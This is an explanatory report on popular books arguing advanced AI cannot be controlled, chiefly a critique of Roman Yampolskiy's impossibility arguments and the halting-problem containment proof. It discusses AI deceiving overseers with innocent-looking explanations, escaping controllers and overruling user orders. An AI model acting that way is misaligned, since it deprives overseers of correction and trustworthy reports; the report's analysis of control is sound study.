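# Popular books of 2022–2026 arguing that advanced AI cannot be controlled

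## Which books are these, and what do they mean by "uncontrollable"?

Between 2023 and 2026, several writers published books for general readers about the worry that people are building artificial intelligence they will not be able to control. The five main books are Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable* (2023), Roman Yampolskiy's *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), Christopher DiCarlo's *Building a God* (2025), James Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026).

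The five authors share much of their vocabulary, but they don't all make the same argument. Yampolskiy holds that nobody could ever control a sufficiently advanced AI, while McKee holds only that people may fail to. These claims require different evidence.

### The vocabulary

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things for which people ordinarily need intelligence, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or planning a route. Most of the recent excitement and alarm concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes how engineers make one. They arrange billions of numbers in repetitive mathematical structures, then spend months running fairly simple optimization algorithms that adjust those numbers while processing trillions of words. The final numbers,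 called weights, determine how the model behaves. A programmer can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can work out how a model will behave by reading 500 billion weights. This is a large part of why people question whether AI can be controlled, even though most people think of a computer as a machine that follows instructions.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Writers use both terms inconsistently. *Help me launch Obsolete* (Lovely, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". In McKenzie's interview with Lovely, *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity*, Lovely takes this economic view further and describes AGI as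 "a machine that makes labor itself". Both definitions are weaker than superintelligence, because a system could meet either one and still be worse than the best humans at many tasks.

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) can also mean something closer to superintelligence. Publishers Weekly's review of *Building a God* explains DiCarlo's AGI as a hypothetical AI that could surpass human cognitive abilities. Yampolskiy devotes a chapter to arguing that human intelligence and AGI are not the same thing. Barrat, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Intelligence Explosion*, writes of a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent" than humans, although no scale exists for measuring this. So "we cannot control AGI" might refer to something like a very good office worker or something beyond any human mind, depending on who wrote it.

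In this report, control means people's lasting ability to direct, correct, limit or shut down an AI system. Alignment is the work of making a system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. If a system has terrible goals but its operators can switch it off whenever they like, they have control without alignment. People have alignment without control if the system's goals are excellent but nobody can switch it off, and they then depend on those goals staying excellent.

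To argue that advanced AI would cause human extinction, an author has to show more than that people would lose control of it. The author also has to show that the uncontrolled system would pursue a goal harmful to people and be able to achieve it.

### Three claims of different strength

The strongest claim is that control is *impossible in principle*, meaning that people could never control a superintelligence, whatever its design. To establish this, an author has to rule out every possible design, including those nobody has thought of yet. No number of examples of today's AI misbehaving can do that. Examples of today's AI behaving well can't refute the claim either, because today's AI is not superintelligence as defined above.

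A more modest claim is that control is *not possible with known methods*, meaning that nobody now knows how to control a superintelligence, though a way may exist. Evidence about present techniques does bear on this claim, and a single method shown to work on such a system would refute it.

"Uncontrollable" can also mean that control is *not achieved under competition*, a claim about companies and states more than about machines. Rivals may skimp on safety because it takes time and money, so they may fail to control their systems even if someone has published a good method for doing it.

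If control is impossible in principle, it is also impossible with known methods. The reverse doesn't hold, since many things that nobody could do in 1900 turned out to be possible. The claim about competition is separate, because it could be true even if engineers had completely solved the technical problem.

These meanings also call for different responses. If control is impossible in principle, the only way to avoid an uncontrolled superintelligence is never to build one. If the methods have not been found yet, it makes sense to wait while researchers look for them. If the problem is rivalry, research alone won't help much, and the rivals need rules that bind all of them.

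### The five books

| Book | Author and occupation | Publisher | Published | Pages | Claim in one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncontrollable* | Darren McKee, writer | No publisher named at launch; on sale through Amazon | November 2023 | Not stated at launch | AI is advancing quickly and people may not be able to fully align or control it |
| *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* | Roman Yampolskiy, associate professor of computer engineering and computer science, University of Louisville | Chapman & Hall | 2024 | 264 | Nobody can ever control a superintelligence |
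| *Building a God* | Christopher DiCarlo, researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis | Prometheus | January 2025 | 352 | AGI might come to disobey the ethical rules people give it, so governments should regulate its development |
| *The Intelligence Explosion* | James Barrat, documentary filmmaker and author | St. Martin's | 2 September 2025 | 336 | Today's AI could lead to a superintelligence that would probably destroy humanity |
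| *Obsolete* | Garrison Lovely, journalist | OR Books and Nation Books | September 2026 (planned for June) | 384 | A few companies are racing to make human labour obsolete, and the public can and should stop them |

Barrat's book very probably came out on 2 September 2025. Macmillan Speakers, the speakers' bureau of his publishing group, announced it for that date, and Linden Tree Books, a bookshop, gives the same date and shows the book on its shelves. NetGalley, which provides advance copies to reviewers, listed it for 16 September.

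The wide release of Lovely's *Obsolete* seems to have slipped from June to September 2026, but the exact day is unclear. In the launch post, Lovely promised copies in May to people who ordered from the publisher and a wide release on 23 June. The Book Company now lists 15 September and 370 pages, while Porchlight lists 29 September and 384 pages. Lovely's website now describes the book as out, and OR Books has it in stock.

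Yampolskiy is the only one of the five whose central claim is that controlling advanced AI is impossible in principle. Five of the thirteen chapter titles in his *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) name things he thinks people cannot do with advanced AI: predict it, explain or comprehend it, verify it, own it and control it. Even people who praised the book differed on how strong its claim is. Barrat's endorsement said that "absolute control is out of reach". The philosopher Marcus Arvan wrote that the research in the book shows AI to be "likely to become uncontrollable", which is a forecast and much weaker than a claim of impossibility.

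McKee's title sounds as strong as Yampolskiy's, but McKee's claim is much weaker. McKee (2023), in *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*, argues that AI capabilities are increasing rapidly, that people "may not be able to fully align or control" advanced systems, and that it would be prudent to act now given the great uncertainty. This is a cautious version of the claim about known methods. When a reader of the announcement raised the title and cover, McKee replied that both have to be short and compelling, and that the inside "is more nuanced and cautious." McKee also thought some alarm was appropriate because the heads of the leading AI companies believe their product could lead to extinction.

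DiCarlo, whose position is close to McKee's, writes that an AGI might gain consciousness and disobey its ethical commands. DiCarlo also criticizes proposals to program human values into AI, asking who would choose the values and what it would mean to act on them. These are objections to particular methods and don't rule out a better one.

Barrat is more pessimistic about the outcome but doesn't clearly make a stronger claim about control. According to the contents list in East Carolina University's library catalogue, three chapters cover the intelligence explosion of the title, the idea that an AI able to improve AI could set off a runaway series of improvements that ends in superintelligence. Barrat thinks such a system would likely destroy humanity, says that technology companies already depend on systems they can't fully control or understand, and doesn't think "we're going to make it".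 But a person can be nearly certain that a problem won't be solved without believing that it can't be. Barrat's position best fits the claim about known methods, combined with pessimism about whether anyone will find new ones in time.

Lovely's main concern is competition. Lovely expects unregulated companies to do only as much alignment work as helps them compete, and fear of foreign rivals to make things worse. Lovely even says that solving the alignment problem is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with the industry's attempt to replace human workers. In one respect this is the most hopeful of the five positions, because the danger comes from what people have chosen to do, and Lovely thinks they can choose to stop.

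### Why they appeared when they did

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people who had never thought about AI were using it. In early 2023 McKee, then still writing *Uncontrollable*, posted a list of the non-technical AI books already on sale and asked what was missing. The main list had forty titles, from Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to a batch from 2022. Their subjects included war, economics, computer chips, deepfakes, business ethics, and even the effect of robots on people's love lives.

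At most five of the forty titles were about whether people could control advanced AI: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020). McKee thought Chivers's book was a bit more about the community of people who worry about AI than about the risks. Eleven of the forty titles dated from 2022, but none of those was mainly about control.

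The list was not exhaustive, and readers suggested several more books. McKee preferred books from the previous five years, which may be why Barrat's earlier book on the same theme, *Our Final Invention* (2013), does not appear. Still, the list largely supports the reason McKee later gave for writing, which was that there were useful posts, podcasts and articles on AI safety but no up-to-date book entirely about it for people new to the issue, including those with no background in science. McKee also told people who already followed the subject that they would probably find little new.

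The gap was partly due to the age of the earlier books. Bostrom and Russell supplied much of the argument that the later books build on, and AISafety.info's reading list, *What are some good books about AI safety?*, still calls Bostrom's case influential. But Bostrom wrote before deep learning, the method behind current AI, became dominant, so his book doesn't cover large language models. Russell's book also came out three years before ChatGPT. Readers who had just tried a chatbot and wanted to know whether to worry had to start with books about a rather different kind of AI.

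By 2025, more of these books were appearing. Barrat returned to his 2013 theme, this time writing about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content). Lovely, writing later still, thought that people focused on AI safety had concentrated too narrowly on technical solutions and that sceptics had dismissed the technology's potential out of hand. Lovely wrote for both groups.

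### Related titles

The best-known book of the period is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a large literature of its own. Several others come close to the subject:

- Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) covers technical safety, collective action and governance, but it is a textbook.
- *The Number* (2022) is a novel in which an AI whose only goal is to make a number go up takes over the world.
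- Olle Häggström's *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking machines"), in Swedish, was on sale by the time of McKee's list; one person who answered McKee thought it a better introduction than either Bostrom's or Russell's.

Robert Wright's *The God Test* (2026) is the hardest book to leave out. According to a review on the blog Finite Ape, the book argues that people should care about AI, not be certain how it will turn out, slow or pause its development, and come together to get a good outcome. This overlaps a lot with McKee, who also stresses uncertainty and wants action, but McKee's central argument is about whether people can align or control these systems. Judging by the review, Wright spends much more of the book on AI as a product of evolution, on higher purpose and on international cooperation. Someone could favour a pause for Wright's reasons without having a view on whether anyone could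 control a superintelligence.

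## What limits does Yampolskiy say no advanced AI can escape?

Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible in principle builds on the other limits named in his chapter titles. His 2024 book devotes a chapter each to prediction, explanation, verification and ownership before turning to control.

Yampolskiy had already made most of these arguments in a 2016 paper on verification, 2019 papers on prediction and explanation, and a 2020 paper on control, which the book's chapters on those subjects rework. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) warned that people who get used to accepting an AI's answers without explanation won't be able to tell when it starts giving wrong or manipulative ones. The publisher's announcement of the book, titled *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, quotes him making the same point in almost the same words.

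Yampolskiy's arguments predate ChatGPT and don't depend on how it works. In the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), a podcast interview, he told the host, Lucas Perry, that he doesn't know what kind of AI will lead to AGI and wants results that hold for every kind. He follows the example of Alan Turing, who proved in the 1930s that no computer program can solve certain problems. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) complains that computer scientists normally ask whether a problem has a solution before trying to solve it, but safety researchers are trying to solve the control problem without asking this first.

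Yampolskiy thinks the limits together leave people "completely at the mercy" of these systems, though he doesn't think each one is fatal by itself. He told Perry that they form a "toolbox", and that someone might disregard any one of them as long as the outcomes were good. He exempts simple programs, saying that people can verify, explain and fully control one that plays tic-tac-toe by fixed rules. His argument concerns a superintelligence acting in situations that nobody planned for.

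### Unpredictability

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to foresee "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goal. He offers a proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of what he wants to show and derives something absurd from it:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
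2. That person could then make all the same decisions, by doing whatever they predicted the machine would do.
3. Anyone who can make all the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

Yampolskiy's usual example of unpredictability is chess. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would choose. If they had, they could have played as well as it did. They could predict only that it would try to win. In the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable*, recorded shortly before the book came out, Yampolskiy says that a chess program would still surprise a weaker player even if it were "completely stupid" in every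 other domain. He expects the problem to get much worse with general systems, because people would have to predict their behaviour in every domain, including domains the systems invent.

The proof is neat, but it only rules out predicting *every* decision. Correctly predicting 999 decisions out of every thousand would not contradict it.

The third step also has a problem. A beginner who owns a copy of a chess program, with the same settings and no randomness, can predict all its moves by running the copy, without becoming a grandmaster. Yampolskiy could fairly answer that the beginner has relied on the program's intelligence, and that running a copy of a superintelligence might be as dangerous as running the original. But that answer would limit the proof to what people can predict unaided.

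People rarely need to know every step. Passengers don't know when their driver will next turn the wheel, but they have a good idea of where they're going. Yampolskiy's paper collects several versions of this objection. Nick Bostrom thought that if people influenced a superintelligence's values, they could predict roughly what the world would look like afterwards, because the system would be able to make the world fit those values. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics rule out some futures. Contributors to Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, described "Vingean uncertainty", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As a program gets smarter, observers become less sure of its exact actions and *more* sure of the final result, just as people playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but expect to lose.

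Yampolskiy accepts much of this objection. He agrees that people can do better than chance, and he compares this to predicting what a physical process will do without following each atom. He concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible but that people can still strive for "Safer AI". He replies, however, that the harm may come on the way to the goal, because there are many ways to reach any desirable result and he thinks most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects.

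In *Unownability of AI*, Yampolskiy imagines people asking an AI for a Covid vaccine. The AI designs one by a process nobody understands, and the vaccine does well in trials. But the AI has also worked out that a smaller human population would give the virus fewer chances to mutate, so it has designed the vaccine to make recipients' grandchildren infertile. People correctly predicted that they would get a working vaccine, but that did little to protect them from this harm.

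The example is a good reply to anyone content to know that the system will achieve its goal, but a weaker one to someone who hopes to know what the system will *not* do. Nobody could predict Deep Blue's next move, but everybody knew it would be legal, and they didn't need to play like Deep Blue to know this. If people could be equally confident that a superintelligence would never harm them, they could tolerate many surprises. The proof by contradiction doesn't show that such confidence is impossible, though it may be.

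Gus Docker, who interviewed Yampolskiy about the book for the Future of Life Institute, objected that investors and everyone else act on uncertain predictions all the time. Yampolskiy answered that an investor may be happy with an 80% chance of making money, but that a 1% chance of everyone dying is different. He added that he would have no right to take that chance on behalf of eight billion people, who can't meaningfully consent to something nobody can predict. Docker suggested keeping the moral question apart from the proofs. This seems right, because one could accept the proofs and still think a tiny risk worth running, or reject them and still refuse the risk.

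### Unexplainability and incomprehensibility

Yampolskiy treats unexplainability and incomprehensibility in one chapter because they are complementary. He defines *unexplainability* as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* is the impossibility of any human completely understanding a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. An AI explaining such a decision can therefore either simplify, leaving out part of the truth, or give a fully accurate explanation that no human can completely understand.

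His example is a bank's AI that looks at a hundred facts about each loan applicant. It rejects someone and explains that the applicant has bad credit. This is easy to follow, but the other facts also contributed to the decision, and the AI might have decided differently based only on the one or two it mentioned. Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute that "the only explanation which is true is the model itself." The bank could instead hand over a copy of the model, meaning all hundred facts and the weights the network gave them, which would be accurate but of no use to the applicant.

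To show that the problem is one of principle, Yampolskiy compares explaining a decision to lossless compression, which shrinks a computer file without losing any information. A useful explanation likewise has to be shorter than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision. No method of lossless compression can shrink every file, because there are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings. With three digits, for instance, there are eight strings and only seven shorter ones (four with two digits, two with one digit, and the empty string). A method that shortened all eight would have to give two of them the same short version, and nobody could tell which one it stood for. So some strings can't be compressed, and by analogy some decisions have no explanation that is both shorter and complete.

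The counting is correct, but the analogy is weak. Strings that won't compress look random, whereas most files people use have a lot of structure, which is why compression software is useful. An AI's decisions have structure too, since it learned from regularities in its data. The argument shows that some conceivable decisions have no short explanation, but not that these include the decisions people would care about.

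Yampolskiy considers one way out, restricting the AI to decisions it can explain. He rejects this because the AI would sometimes have to pass over the best decision, which may itself be unsafe. But this drawback doesn't make the restriction impossible. A hospital might well choose a slightly worse system that its doctors could understand. Yampolskiy himself suggests, in *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, that people could give up some capability in return for some control.

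Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility starts from the idea that a perfect explanation of a decision would be a proof that it was correct. A chess program, for example, could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. But proofs can be arbitrarily long and complicated, and people can't follow all of them. Engineers could in principle turn any neural network into an enormous list of "if" statements that people could read but still wouldn't understand.

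The rest of Yampolskiy's case is about the limits of human minds. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might weigh a million at once. Adults tell a five-year-old that a seed from daddy and an egg from mommy join together, because the child wouldn't understand a lecture on DNA. Yampolskiy expects the gap between a superintelligence and the cleverest human to be even larger than the gap between adult and child. He told Perry that writing things down and using computers would help, but not enough.

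The queen sacrifice is an odd example for him to choose, because a strong player can often follow a forced checkmate from beginning to end, and then the explanation is both completely accurate and understandable. That fits his definitions, which cover only "certain decisions", but it contradicts the paper's conclusion, where he writes that a non-trivial explanation "can't be both accurate and understandable".

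People also get by on partial explanations. Perry, who interviewed Yampolskiy for the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that parents simplify nearly everything they tell their children, which does no harm if the parents have the children's interests at heart. Yampolskiy agreed that someone could live like this with a superintelligence. "But you just surrendered control to this other agent," he said. He also granted that leaving out one minor factor may not matter when the two minds are nearly equal, but he thinks the unexplained share of each decision would grow with the gap between them.

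This is a convincing answer to the comparison with parents, since a child with wonderful parents still isn't in charge of the household. It is a weaker objection to partial explanations in general, because people who want control usually want the answer to a particular question. A regulator may need to know whether the bank's AI used race, and an engineer may need to know why a system failed last Tuesday. Neither needs an account of all hundred factors, but both need the partial account to be honest. Yampolskiy doubts they could count on that, since an advanced AI could work out which lies a particular person would believe. This worry seems to me the more serious one, and it doesn't depend on compression or the length of proofs.

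Perry also raised the idea of a ladder, in which each AI helps people understand and control a slightly smarter one. Yampolskiy called it "a great proposal" and was glad that people were working on it, but he worried that every extra step and agent adds another way for errors to enter.

### Unverifiability

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that nobody can ever verify a mathematical proof, a computer program or an AI system with complete certainty. His main reason is an infinite regress, because whoever or whatever does the checking must also be checked. A mathematician checking a proof can make mistakes, so a second person should check the mathematician's work, and a third should check the second's. A computer can take over the checking, but its software may have bugs, so it needs checking as well. The chain usually ends with one human being, whom nobody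 knows how to verify.

Each check still helps. If one checker misses a given mistake one time in ten, and a second is just as good and makes mistakes independently, both will miss it only one time in a hundred. A third such checker reduces that to one in a thousand. The chance of missing the mistake never reaches zero, and it falls more slowly if the checkers tend to miss the same mistakes. Errors are common in practice. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and estimates for software that range from about two to fifty bugs per thousand lines of code. He also mentions a 200-terabyte computer-generated proof that no human will ever read.

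AI adds a difficulty that ordinary software doesn't have, because it can learn new behaviour and act in situations its designers never considered. If a system keeps learning after a team tests it, it is no longer the system they tested. Even if the team stops the learning, they still have to show that the system would behave well in circumstances they hadn't thought of. Yampolskiy told Courthouse News, in *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book*, that "we don't really know what it learns" or how it will act in novel situations.

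These are two arguments, and the second is much better. The first, the regress of verifiers, applies to everything anyone has ever checked. If it made a superintelligence unverifiable in a worrying sense, it would do the same to the tic-tac-toe program, which Yampolskiy says people can verify. The second, about learning and new situations, does apply to advanced AI in particular, but it has nothing to do with a regress.

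Mathematicians and engineers typically stop the regress by making the last checker very small. The program that finds a proof can be huge and untrustworthy, because a separate program confirms that each line of the finished proof follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. That second program can be short enough for many people to read in full. An enormous AI could write a proof of its own safety, and people would only have to trust the checker.

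Yampolskiy knows about such programs and says that people believe them to be more accurate than human mathematicians. He replies that the checker might still contain a mistake and that the hardware it runs on might fail. Having the checker verify itself wouldn't help, because the same mistake could make it report that it is correct. All this is true, but it leaves only a very small doubt. He more or less concedes this when he writes that probabilistic methods should give people "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". He ends his acknowledgements by saying that his own argument also isn't guaranteed to be correct "but probably is".

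He could draw a better reply from the same paper, which quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith as saying that a program "proven correct" may still not do what you intend. Even a flawless checker can confirm only that a proof establishes a particular statement. Somebody first has to write that statement, and nobody knows how to write "this system will not harm people" in mathematical form. The paper also quotes researchers on verified AI who doubt that anyone can even list the features of the outside world that such a proof would have to account for.

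### How much of this has anyone proved?

Yampolskiy calls these limits impossibility results, the mathematical term for proofs that something can't be done. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, one of the more sceptical assessments of them, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed several dozen from mathematics, economics, control theory and AI safety, and recorded whether anyone had proved each one.

They sorted the results by what makes the thing impossible:

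- *Deduction*: there are truths that no system of proof can reach.
- *Induction*: a limited amount of experience always fits more than one theory.
- *Indistinguishability*: different inner workings can produce the same visible behaviour.
- *Trade-offs*: nobody can have the most of everything at once, as with voting systems, none of which has all the properties people would like.
- *Intractability*: the task is possible in principle but would take too much time or memory.

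The limits from the book did not all do well.

| Limit | Has anyone proved it, according to Brcic and Yampolskiy? | Their reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Yes, but not rigorously | The proof depends on a definition of superhuman intelligence that it never states |
| Unexplainability | No | The argument assumes that an explanation is a proof, and doesn't say what accuracy is measured against |
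| Incomprehensibility | No, in Yampolskiy's version | The argument makes the same assumption, and defines understanding only vaguely |
| Unverifiability | Yes | None listed |

Brcic and Yampolskiy derive unverifiability from Rice's theorem, a result about computer programs, while the 2016 paper relies mostly on the regress. They note that the proof of unpredictability doesn't rule out predictions that are imperfect but precise enough, and they ask, but don't answer, how much predictability would be sufficient.

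The survey also contains a new result about explanations, called the "unfairness of explainability" and supported by a sketch of a proof. It involves a decision-maker, an explainer and a verifier who can veto the decision. The only perfect explanation is a complete record of the computation, which the verifier can't follow, so the explainer supplies something simpler. But many simpler explanations fit the same decision, some innocent and some not, and the verifier can't tell which is true. A dishonest decision-maker can therefore choose harmful decisions that have innocent-looking explanations, and it will do this better the more it knows about the verifier. The survey notes that courts and politics already work this way without AI. Unlike the earlier arguments, this result deals with dishonesty directly, and it explains why a partial explanation might be worse than none.

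Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can have a 100% guarantee of safety, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". They ask how high the probability of safety must be, and compare the question to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small probability should decide what you do when the stakes are infinite.

Writing alone, Yampolskiy is less patient with probabilities, and says that where humanity's existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". He seems to mean that partial safety isn't enough. Taken literally, the statement can't be right, because a 1% chance of extinction is much better than a 50% chance, and he says himself in the book's announcement that making AI safer in proportion to people's efforts beats doing nothing.

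On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy reasonably argues that controlling a superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine", one that never fails however advanced the AI becomes and whoever attacks it. Even a system with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal failure each year would more likely than not fail within 700 years. This assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, though, and people who survived the first century with such a system might learn how to lower it. The proofs about prediction, explanation and verification don't show whether they could.

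### Ownership, personhood and consciousness

The chapter on ownership applies the earlier limits to a legal question. Yampolskiy argues that to own something intangible a person must show that they control it, so nobody can own an AI that nobody controls. He adds that thieves can copy AI models, and that a self-improving model might change until its owner could no longer identify it. The argument depends on the other limits but doesn't support them. It also assumes uncontrollability, which the book doesn't argue for until the next chapter. The law may also require less than full control. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) proposes that an AI nobody can trace to its creator be assigned to a traceable owner, who would accept liability and pay the taxes.

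The book closes with what Routledge calls "philosophical and existential considerations", including chapters on whether an AI could be a legal person or be conscious. These questions matter for ownership, since owning a conscious being with rights would be a kind of slavery. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that making current AI systems legal persons would probably create more difficulties than it solved, partly because an AI without assets couldn't pay for the harm it did. The book's main argument doesn't depend on these questions, because a machine with no rights or feelings could be just as hard to predict, understand and verify as a conscious one.

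## Do those limits show that superintelligence cannot be controlled?

Yampolskiy thinks they do, when combined with some arguments about control itself. Alone, the limits on prediction, explanation and verification show at most that nobody can be *certain* how a superintelligence will behave. In his 2020 paper on control, Yampolskiy makes the much stronger claim that researchers won't find a safe design for superintelligence because "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist." He kept the sentence in the book.

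He asks how people can stay safely in control while benefiting from something more intelligent than they are. He considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who solved that could handle the easier ones. This approach is sensible for finding a solution but not for showing that none exists, because people might still control a superintelligence that can't rewrite itself even if nobody could control one that can. He leaves the easier cases to future work.

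### One order, four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

- *Explicit control*: the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- *Implicit control*: the car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
- *Aligned control*: the car guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop.
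- *Delegated control*: the car doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because it has worked out that the passenger could do with some exercise.

With each successive kind of control, the car uses more of its own judgement and the passenger has less say. Yampolskiy concludes that people have to trade control against safety. Under literal obedience, the passenger stays in charge but ends up stopped in fast traffic. Delegation may benefit the passenger's health, but it lets the car make the decisions. Implicit and aligned control sacrifice some control and some safety, and guarantee neither.

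The same trade-off explains why he thinks a value-aligned AI must sometimes refuse its user. In *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, he says such a system may answer an explicit order with "no" because it is trying to do what the person actually wants. "Humanity is either protected or respected ..." he writes. Suppose the passenger is drunk and orders the car to let them out on a highway bridge. A car that puts the passenger's welfare first will keep its doors shut, which keeps the passenger safe but overrules their decision.

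He is right that such a system must sometimes refuse orders, since people do give orders they would regret. But a refusal isn't necessarily a loss of control. A car that won't go into reverse at 70 miles an hour is still under human control, because engineers chose that behaviour and could change it. Lasting control depends on whether people can still change what the system refuses to do. A system could refuse a dangerous order and still accept every order to shut down.

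Two recent papers also take a broader view of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a school teacher or a political party can be "in control", and questions whether control means dictating what others do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people don't have to approve every action if they limit the system's permissions, monitor it automatically and test in advance what to do when something goes wrong. They do need enough information to notice a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the system. A superintelligence might well deprive them of all three, but showing that it would requires a further argument.

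In discussing delegated control, Yampolskiy mainly criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Yampolskiy replies that such an AI would serve an imagined, improved humanity whose values present-day people might find alien. This is a fair worry, but he goes too far when he adds that an ideal advisor must have different values from ours to be very useful. A doctor and her patient can both want the patient to get better, and the doctor is still useful because she knows more medicine.

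### An order that nobody can obey

In his proof against explicit control, Yampolskiy gives an AI a single order, "Disobey!" He argues that the AI is uncontrolled whether it obeys or disobeys, because either response violates the order. He modelled the argument on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of mathematics rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can't prove.

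The argument shows that no agent can obey every possible order, but it doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence. It applies equally to a soldier, a dog or a voice-operated lamp. By the same reasoning, adding a "Disobey!" button to the tic-tac-toe program that Yampolskiy considers fully controllable would make it uncontrollable. So either nobody controls anything, or control doesn't require obedience to self-contradictory orders. A car that stops when told "Stop!" and gives an error message when told "Disobey!" is under control in every sense its passengers care about.

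### Can people control something smarter than themselves?

The book's argument depends mostly on the claim that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. Yampolskiy sees no evidence that they can. He also argues that whatever controls a superintelligence has to be at least as smart as it is, so people would already need a controlled superintelligence before they could build one.

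He supports this with a theorem from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves and each other. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must be a model of the thing it regulates. He argues that people can't model a superintelligence and therefore can't regulate one.

The theorem is about the best possible regulator, though, and worse ones can still be good enough. A thermostat keeps a house warm without a model of its draughts. It reacts only once the room is already slightly too cold, so Ashby said that regulators of this type can never be 100 percent efficient. A controller also doesn't always have to be as clever as what it controls, as the short proof-checking programs show.

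These examples are weak because draughts and proofs don't try to escape. Yampolskiy's paper quotes Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who grant that controlling a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to get away. But they add that people have one advantage, which is that they design the system and decide its goals. In their view, greater intelligence is no threat in a system that only strives to help. The dispute is therefore about whether designers can reliably give a system the goals they intend. Nobody has shown how to do this for a superintelligence. That makes control impossible with known methods, but Yampolskiy makes a stronger claim.

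### What computability theory rules out

A more mathematical case for uncontrollability rests on two theorems about computer programs. The *halting problem* is to work out, from a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no single method gets this right for every program. Formally:

No single algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input.

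The proof shows that, for any proposed method, a programmer can write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

*Rice's theorem* extends this to almost any question about what programs compute. It covers every "non-trivial" property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. If φₚ is the function that program p computes, then:

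> For every non-trivial property P of computable functions, the set {p : φₚ has P} is undecidable.

"Undecidable" means that no method can correctly sort every program into those that have the property and those that don't.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied these ideas to dangerous AI. A journal published the paper in 2021, and it has become a standard reference for the impossibility of control. The argument goes like this:

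1. Suppose someone had a checker that could tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
4. So the checker could solve the halting problem for any T. Since nobody can do that, the checker can't exist.

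Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that containing it is impossible in principle.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish Yampolskiy's claim that no program is both superintelligent and safe. It shows that for every checker there is some program the checker can't judge correctly. One could accept the proof and still hope to build a safe superintelligence by running only programs that one has managed to check.

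Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that although nobody can determine whether an *arbitrary* AI is aligned, engineers can build one from parts they have proved safe, combining them only in ways that keep the result safe.

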